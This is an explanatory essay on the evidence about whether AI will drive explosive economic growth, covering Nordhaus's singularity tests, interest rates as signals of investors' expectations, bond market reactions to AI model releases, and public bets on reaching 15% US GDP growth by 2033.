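Here *s* is capital's share of national income, *AK* is the amount of capital adjusted for its quality, and *L* is the number of workers. Suppose the workforce is constant and *AK* grows by 15% a year. Output then grows by 6% a year if *s* is 40%, and by 12% if *s* is 80%. The economy also makes its own information capital, so higher output lets it make more, which speeds up growth again.

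Whether *s* rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If it is above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that capital's share of income rises towards 100%. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and progress in computing eventually stops adding to growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, because output grew much faster than labour's share of it shrank.

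### The six tests

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above one | Close to one, with no reliable way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
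| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity grows fast outside the technology industries | No broad increase up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses the objection that official statistics miss what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the firms that buy them should have unexplained productivity gains.

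Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were quickly becoming cheaper, which would raise overall growth. In data on 89 categories going back to 1929, consumers were shifting slightly away from those goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. If that share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% in the United States around 2100, give or take 20 years. The information capital trend would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was probably at least 100 years away.

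Straight lines are a poor way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate. In the model, capital's share rises each year by

(1 − 1/*σ*) × *s*(1 − *s*) × *g*(*AK*/*L*)

where *σ* is the elasticity. Take Nordhaus's value of 1.25, a share of 40% (roughly the level in 2015), and quality-adjusted capital per worker that grows by 13% a year. The share then rises by 0.6 points a year, only a little faster than it actually rose after 2000. On this test alone, the real economy looked much like one heading for a singularity within a lifetime. But output in the simulated economy would already be growing by 40% of 13%, or about 5% a year, more than twice the actual rate. The weak productivity growth is therefore much better evidence for Nordhaus's conclusion than the slow rise in capital's share.

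The six tests also overlap. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* grouped them into two pieces of evidence. The commenter accepted that both count against an early singularity but still gave it a meaningful probability. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model although the rate of innovation never changes. The tests therefore don't cover AI that speeds up research, a mechanism that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu all rely on.

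### The same signs in 2026

Nordhaus's data end before ChatGPT, and some of his indicators have since moved towards acceleration. Productivity growth has picked up, although economists disagree about how much of that comes from AI. Workers' share of GDP has been falling, according to a Reuters column from about May 2026, so capital's share has been rising. The column also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, so information capital is probably also becoming a larger part of total capital.

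These signs can reflect spending on building AI as well as output made with it. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre in Virginia, including $6 billion of imported chips. That year, US GDP rises by $4 billion and information capital rises by $10 billion, even if nobody ever pays to use the data centre. Output made with AI shows up elsewhere, for example at an insurer that handles more claims with the same staff.

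Nordhaus's last test best separates the two because it measures only productivity outside the technology industries. In 2026 the Federal Reserve economists judged that AI had so far done little for national productivity, which suggests that the result of this test is still close to negative.

Another useful test is the share of business income that goes to computers. Nordhaus's model requires it to rise, but Jones and Tonetti found that it had fallen since about 2000. Unlike a few years of heavy construction, a lasting rise would show that customers were paying for the computing.

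### Shenk's three assumptions

Anton Shenk's May 2026 article in AI Frontiers traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions and names data that would test each one.

| Assumption in dispute | Evidence against fast growth | Evidence against modest growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI will learn to do hard tasks, such as diagnosis or teaching | Copywriters' wages fall, while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value | Wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain |
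| Institutions will let firms use it | Adoption levels off where licensing and liability rules apply | Adoption speeds up in health care and other regulated sectors |
| AI can automate innovation | Scientific productivity keeps declining | Patents per research dollar and success rates in clinical trials rise, and results grow with computing power rather than staff |

Shenk thought the sceptics were ahead "on points". US Census Bureau data showed that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI. Wage gaps weren't shrinking, and scientific productivity hadn't started to rise. But he added that people who expect explosive growth are making claims about later years, not 2026.

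If AI masters easy tasks before hard ones, the wage test won't distinguish the two sides for some years, because both predict that copywriters' wages will fall before nurses' wages do. The regulation test is better, because a sceptic like Clancy expects health care to adopt AI slowly however good the technology becomes.

Part of Shenk's verdict on innovation is already out of date in mathematics. Four months after the article, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, using AI agents rather than a larger staff of mathematicians. Those who forecast fast growth would expect to see this kind of result first. But mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory or patients, so trial results and drug approvals remain the harder test.

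### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Unlike statistics, which describe the recent past, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if people expect rapid growth, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, should rise long before the growth arrives. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to go without things now, so they save less or borrow more, and lenders can charge more.

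The simplest version is

*r* = *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *δ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When *γ* is one, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar. Someone whose income will be 15% higher next year therefore needs about $1.15 then to make up for a dollar given up today, plus about a cent for impatience. With *γ* at one and *δ* at 1%, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 15% implies 16%.

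Fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to *δ*. High rates would therefore be consistent with investors expecting AI either to enrich people or to kill them, while low rates would suggest they expected neither. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low in January 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI on this scale was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

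Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates because shares would be worthless after extinction, a government might seize the profits, and the winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future profits. If *γ* is above one, rates rise by more than growth does, so news of faster growth can lower share prices on average.

### What past rates show

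Chow and colleagues tested the link with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so they didn't have to guess what inflation investors expected. In the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared real rates with professional growth forecasts for up to 89 countries. When expected growth changed by one percentage point, real rates moved in the same direction by about half a point on average.

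Real interest rates tend to rise with expected growth, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. The data also include no growth rates close to 15%, so applying the pattern to such growth is a large extrapolation. If real rates rise by half a percentage point for each point of expected growth, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 15% would still raise them by an easily noticeable 6.5 points, compared with 13 points if they rose one-for-one.

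The effect on interest rates would be much easier to miss if investors thought fast growth was possible but not certain. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 15% after 15 years. The equation gives a price for a 30-year bond in each case, and a cautious investor pays the average of the two prices, weighted by the probability of each case.

| Probability of the jump to 15% growth | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
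|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

The yield rises slowly at first because the bond is worth most if growth stays low, and that case dominates the average price. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are consistent both with ruling it out and with giving it a 10% to 20% chance, as Clancy does.

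Actual rates have risen by far less than confidence in rapid growth from AI would require. Many US estimates of the neutral real rate, the short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, rose by about one percentage point between 2020 and the end of 2025 (Christensen and Rudebusch, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, 2026). In a March 2026 interview, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

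### How much to trust the market

The simplest objection is that bond investors know little about AI. Chow and colleagues answer that people with money at stake have good reason to learn, and that a few well-informed traders can move prices even if most households never think about AI. Their answer holds only if those traders can profit before they run out of money or patience.

Traders can profit before the growth itself arrives. If the real yield on a 30-year bond rises from 3% to 5%, its price falls by about 44%, so a trader who has bet against the bond profits as soon as other investors change their minds. But they might take a decade to do so, and the trader has to pay to keep the bet open. The winnings would also come when everyone expects either to be rich or to die soon, and extra money matters less in both cases. The market can therefore stay wrong for longer than the simple argument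 suggests, although a trader who expects opinion to shift within two or three years still has a strong reason to act.

A more serious problem is that the equation assumes broadly shared growth. Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI replaces most human labour and the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. It falls because people who fear for their wages save more and want safe bonds. Chow and colleagues had considered models with unequal households and found that growth still raises rates if the people most eager to save share in it, so the dispute is about whether those people would share in the growth from AI.

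New products could also weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, an extra dollar might be worth more in the future than now, even to someone much richer. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might then not raise rates, but argue that the risk of extinction still would.

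Many things besides AI move interest rates, including inflation, ageing populations and government debt. US inflation reached 3.8% in April 2026 after the war in Iran pushed up energy prices, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*. Chow and colleagues reply that AI on the scale they consider would outweigh all other influences. That is true if investors are nearly certain that such AI is coming. A 10% chance would add only 0.3 points in the example above, less than the rise since 2020 that economists are still trying to explain.

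Even central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the neutral rate, because firms will invest more and households will save less. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI lowers costs so much that rates can stay lower. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the bond manager PIMCO, suggests that AI may lower neutral rates for some years even if it raises growth later.

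### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how bond investors react to AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too.

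Andrews and Farboodi compared these falls with changes around randomly chosen dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a 30-day window. They then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier, as they did around the time of 17 releases, or later, as they did for the other 13. The falls in yields were concentrated around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress. No single release accounts for the pattern, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

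The direction was the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' equation predicts. Andrews and Farboodi were "very, very surprised", according to OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026). A simple model with *γ* at two gives two possible explanations, neither of them an obvious response to better AI. Either each release made investors lower their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over 30 years, or it made them lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world without scarcity, by about 0.1 points.

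Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations. The gains may go to people other than those who set bond prices, as in Maresca's model. They may go to wealthy households that save most of their extra income, partly in safe bonds. Or faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. The third explanation has the least support, because the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases.

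Christensen and Rudebusch used narrower three-day windows around 26 releases and also found a decline, with their four estimates of the neutral real rate falling by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points over these windows. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise in the neutral rate since 2020, and rates fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings, so most of the rise remains unexplained. Both studies could miss gradual changes in beliefs, for instance as companies report how AI has affected their profits.

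These results suggest that investors pay attention to AI, which weakens the objection that they know nothing about it. But the results also make low rates harder to interpret. If good news about AI lowers yields because investors expect unequal gains, low yields can't show that investors expect slow growth.

Investment data suggest higher growth expectations than interest rates do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from the scale of technology companies' AI spending that those companies expect fast GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. Companies building data centres and investors buying government bonds may have different expectations.

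### Signs that could separate the camps by 2030

Both camps expect better AI models, more spending on data centres and falling pay for some kinds of routine writing. Both can also accept a rise of about one percentage point in productivity growth, and such a rise would be slow to confirm. Suppose that yearly productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For a change to stand out by two standard errors takes about

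(2 × 1.5/change in points)² years

It takes nine years to confirm a one-point rise and one year to confirm a three-point rise. Economists would therefore see an explosion in the statistics almost at once, but would need most of a decade to confirm the gains that many of them expect.

Faster productivity growth outside the technology industries would be the most useful early sign. If that growth rose by three percentage points for several years, and the rise was not a recovery from a recession, it would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's forecast or with most of the economists' answers in the 2025–2026 survey. Rapid adoption of AI in hospitals and on building sites would be evidence against Clancy's bottlenecks before it had much effect on GDP.

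If AI could do nearly all remote work by 2030 but adoption stalled and productivity outside technology barely changed, people who expect growth to follow quickly from capabilities would have to explain the delay. Ordinary growth in 2030 would not challenge the forecast of someone who expects capable AI only in the 2040s, because that forecast already includes it.

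## Bets on future growth

On 14 August 2026 Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, offered on X to bet that AI wouldn't soon cause explosive growth. Within two days he had opponents, a partner and detailed terms, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out. Moll's side loses if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person rises within a single year to at least 15% above its previous peak, and wins otherwise.

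William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, took the other side with Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Tom Cohen. Together they staked $60,000 on fast growth. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho staked $200,000, for a combined $240,000, or four times as much.

The pot had reached $425,000 by 1 September, according to a post by Moll in Smith (2026), *Roundup #88*. Alex Imas had joined Moll, and Albanie had raised his stake. If they kept the same odds, Imas put up $100,000 against another $25,000 from Albanie. Imas and Albanie both work at Google DeepMind, so their employer's interests don't explain why they disagree. By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Hanson had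 forecast that the economy might one day double every month, but he expected this "within a century or so", which is consistent with betting against explosive growth by 2033.

### How the terms prevent disputes

The bet compares GDP per person in each quarter with its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. If it used ordinary yearly growth instead, a recovery from a recession could decide it. Output that falls from 100 to 85 and returns to 100 a year later has grown by almost 18% in that year, but is no higher than before the recession. US GDP was about 12% higher in the spring of 2021 than a year earlier, mostly because lockdowns had cut it in 2020. Moll posted the clause about the previous peak, which protects his side of the bet.

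MacAskill posted a clause under which only human beings count as people when calculating GDP per person. If official statistics ever added 340 million AI systems to the population, about as many as there are Americans, GDP per person would halve. Without the clause, MacAskill's side could then lose the bet during an enormous boom.

The bettors agreed to use quarterly figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which revises its first estimates. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for BEA's third estimate. Revisions made after the bet is settled don't change the outcome. If BEA stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides, but the bettors haven't chosen one yet.

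The stakes rise with consumer prices. If prices go up by 20% and MacAskill loses, he would owe Moll $12,000 instead of $10,000. Each person bets against a named opponent, so nobody has to cover a partner's debts. If MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity, and the terms give examples of acceptable charities. Nobody has deposited any money, so payment depends on the bettors' honour.

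No clause covers benefits that GDP leaves out. If a free AI system replaces paid visits to a doctor, patients may be better off while measured output falls. Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may miss some of what people gain from AI. MacAskill's side could lose even if AI had visibly transformed everyday life.

### Why the bettors took their sides

Moll and Imas published their essay about three weeks after the bet. They argue that double-digit growth needs five conditions to hold at once, from fast automation across the economy to automated research. They doubt, for example, that people will keep spending heavily on what AI produces, because extra income may go to things that AI can't fully produce, such as work that is too messy to automate, products that need scarce materials, and services that are valuable because a person provides them.

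Because all five must hold, the total probability is lower than it might seem. If they were independent, each would need a 72% chance of holding by 2033 for the chance of all five to reach 20%, the probability at which the bet is fair. But they probably aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely. This raises the chance that all five hold.

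Moll and Imas have a baseline of 4% to 5% annual growth for the next 10 to 15 years. They don't rule out explosive growth, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They support their baseline by looking at future levels of income before growth rates. Growth of 16.6% a year would make Americans ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30, even though it sounds like just a faster version of growth in China. A slow start raises the growth rate needed later to reach the same income. Doubling income in 15 years takes 4.7% a year, but if growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it has to average 6.1% for the next ten.

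This argument is stronger against lasting double-digit growth than against the event in the bet, which needs only one fast year. Six years of 2% growth followed by one of 15% would leave Americans about 30% richer at the end of 2033. Steady growth of 3.8% a year, which is below Moll and Imas's own baseline, would do the same. But a sudden jump from 2% to 15% is unlikely. If growth instead rose each year, from 2% through 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 11% to 15%, Americans would be 60% richer, as they would be with steady growth of 6.9% a year.

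In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published 17 months before the bet, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply has been growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few per cent. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate. They also expect an "industrial explosion", in which AI and robots build factories that make more robots.

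A century of growth at 2% a year multiplies income by about seven. If the same increase took ten years, growth would be 22% a year, well above the bet's threshold. But this assumes that income keeps pace with technology, which Moll and Imas doubt, and even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven. The acceleration would also have to reach the economy by 2033, and the general argument doesn't imply that date.

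### What the result will show

Suppose MacAskill gives fast growth by 2033 a probability *p*. His $10,000 bet has a positive expected return if

*p* × $40,000 > (1 − *p*) × $10,000

which is true when *p* is above 20%. The odds therefore suit anyone above 20% on MacAskill's side and anyone below it on Moll's. They don't show how far from 20% a bettor is, since someone who thinks the chance is 19% and someone who thinks it is 1% could both side with Moll.

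MacAskill's side can also accept the bet while expecting to lose it, because the odds favor anyone who sees a better than 20% chance of one exceptional year. Someone could believe that and still agree with the AI experts' median forecast in the 2025–2026 survey, which was 5.3% growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress. Smith describes the bettors as forecasting 15% growth and contrasts this with the experts' 5.3%. The bettors probably do expect faster growth than most AI experts, but the odds alone don't show how much faster.

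Bayes' rule shows how much the result should change an observer's mind. Suppose optimists give fast growth by 2033 a 30% chance and sceptics give it 2%. If it happens, the result favours the optimists by a factor of 30/2, or 15. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptics by a factor of 98/70, or 1.4, because they gave that outcome a 98% chance and the optimists gave it 70%.

| Optimists' probability, if sceptics say 2% | No fast growth favours sceptics by | Fast growth favours optimists by |
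|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 5 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 15 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 30 |

In the 30% case, an observer who starts out trusting both camps equally should give the sceptics 58% if Moll wins and the optimists 94% if MacAskill wins. Both camps think Moll is more likely to win, so the expected result is also the less informative one. A win for Moll would be even weaker evidence against people who expect fast growth later. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so someone with similar expectations might give the bet's event only a 10% chance.

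Observers can also learn more from the growth data than from who wins the bet. If growth per person climbs to 12% in 2033, Moll wins, but observers should move towards MacAskill's view of the economy. If growth stays at 2% through seven years of rapid AI progress, the sceptics deserve more credit than the factor of 1.4 suggests, because the optimists would have to explain why such capable AI had so little effect.

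### Four older bets

The American economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet on a much smaller difference in growth. Gordon thinks that recent inventions matter less for productivity than electricity or the car did, while Brynjolfsson expects a large gain once firms reorganise around AI. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the beginning of 2020 to the end of 2029.

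Matthew Barnett, who later founded Mechanize with Besiroglu and Erdil, bet on explosive growth against Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI. He then made a similar bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, whose *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. Caplan also bet against Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, and describes that bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

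| Bet | What the side expecting more change needs | Deadline | Fair probability | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and Gordon | US productivity growth above 1.8% a year | End of 2029 | 50% | Close, with Brynjolfsson probably ahead |
| Barnett and Sanders | World output or energy use above 130% of its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | 20% | Far off, with output growing about 3% a year |
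| Barnett and Caplan | The same, for output only | Start of 2043 | 20% | The same |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 17% | About 1.06 times the 2024 level |

Productivity growth averaged about 1.8% from the end of 2019 to mid-2025, almost exactly the threshold in Brynjolfsson and Gordon's bet, and it has picked up since. Even if Brynjolfsson wins, AI may not be the reason, because Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attributed most of the recent pickup to older causes.

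Barnett's argument is much the same as Besiroglu's, that AI workers could multiply far faster than people. Caplan replies with Kahneman's warning that things seem more important than they are while you are thinking about them. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, and asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade. This overstates what Barnett needs to win, because output growing 30% a year takes 2.6 years to double. When Caplan made the bet, he already expected to lose an earlier one with Barnett about whether AI could do well in his economics exams, but that evidently didn't change his view of growth.

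Slow permitting matters more in a bet on world growth than in a bet on one country's growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If other countries kept growing at 3%, the US economy would have to grow by about 111% in one year for world growth to reach 30%.

Karnofsky's bet follows Moll and Imas's advice, since it sets a level of output instead of a growth rate. To quadruple output in 20 years, the world economy has to grow by an average of 7.2% a year, or by 11.5% a year from 2034 if growth stays at 3% until then. The same growth path could therefore win one bet and lose the other. A single year of 30% growth and 3% in every other year would win Barnett's bet, but output would reach only 2.3 times its 2024 level. Steady growth of 8% would win Karnofsky's bet but not Barnett's.

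The bettors also disagree about what to measure. MacAskill and Moll rely on official GDP, which is hard to dispute but might leave out important production. Karnofsky and Caplan want to count all production, including goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes. No statistical office publishes such a figure, so Caplan will judge the bet himself. Barnett and Sanders added energy use, a physical measure that doesn't depend on how statisticians value new products.

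Choices like these are probably the most useful part of the bets so far. In the survey after the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave inconsistent answers about 15% growth when a question called it "transformative AI". A bettor who would owe $40,000 if a definition were met has a strong reason to read it carefully before agreeing to the bet.

### What the stakes do to the odds

Extra money is worth less to richer people, and fast growth would make many people richer. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, and incomes in 2033 are 60% above today's with fast growth but only 15% above without it. A dollar won after fast growth is then worth 28% less than a dollar lost without it. MacAskill's partners should accept 4 to 1 odds only if they put the chance of fast growth above 26%, instead of 20%. Adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't correct this,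 because a richer person still benefits less from the same purchasing power.

MacAskill avoids part of the problem by having his winnings go to charity. But $40,000 for AI safety might achieve less after AI has transformed the economy than it would now.

Barnett, Sanders and Caplan instead set their stakes as an investment in the S&P 500 index of American shares, because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in the world Barnett expects. If shares rise in line with incomes, the larger payout makes up for the lower value of each dollar, and the fair probability returns to 20%. But shares might not keep up, because fast growth should come with higher interest rates, which can push share prices down.

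Catastrophe is harder to bet on. Karnofsky wins if world output halves, but no money changes hands if either man dies or becomes incapacitated first. Suppose he gives a 10% chance to output quadrupling and a 10% chance to it halving. His 20% total chance of winning is above the break-even 17%, so the bet appears to be worth $200 to him on average. But if he could collect in only half of the catastrophes, he would lose $50 on average. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction has even less reason to bet on it, although the same fear should raise interest rates. The sceptic can pay first and get the money back with interest if humanity survives, but must then trust someone who thinks repayment unlikely.

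Few people make such bets, and those who do have unusually strong opinions, money to spare or a public reputation that benefits from betting. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok, known for calling a bet a tax on bullshit, wrote that he thought neither side of the 2026 bet was bluffing and that he would have sided with Moll. Sincere bettors can still be unrepresentative. Ho supplied five sixths of the original money against fast growth, so the size of the pot mostly reflects one person's confidence and means. The 20% figure came from two days of negotiation on X, not from a market with thousands of buyers and sellers.
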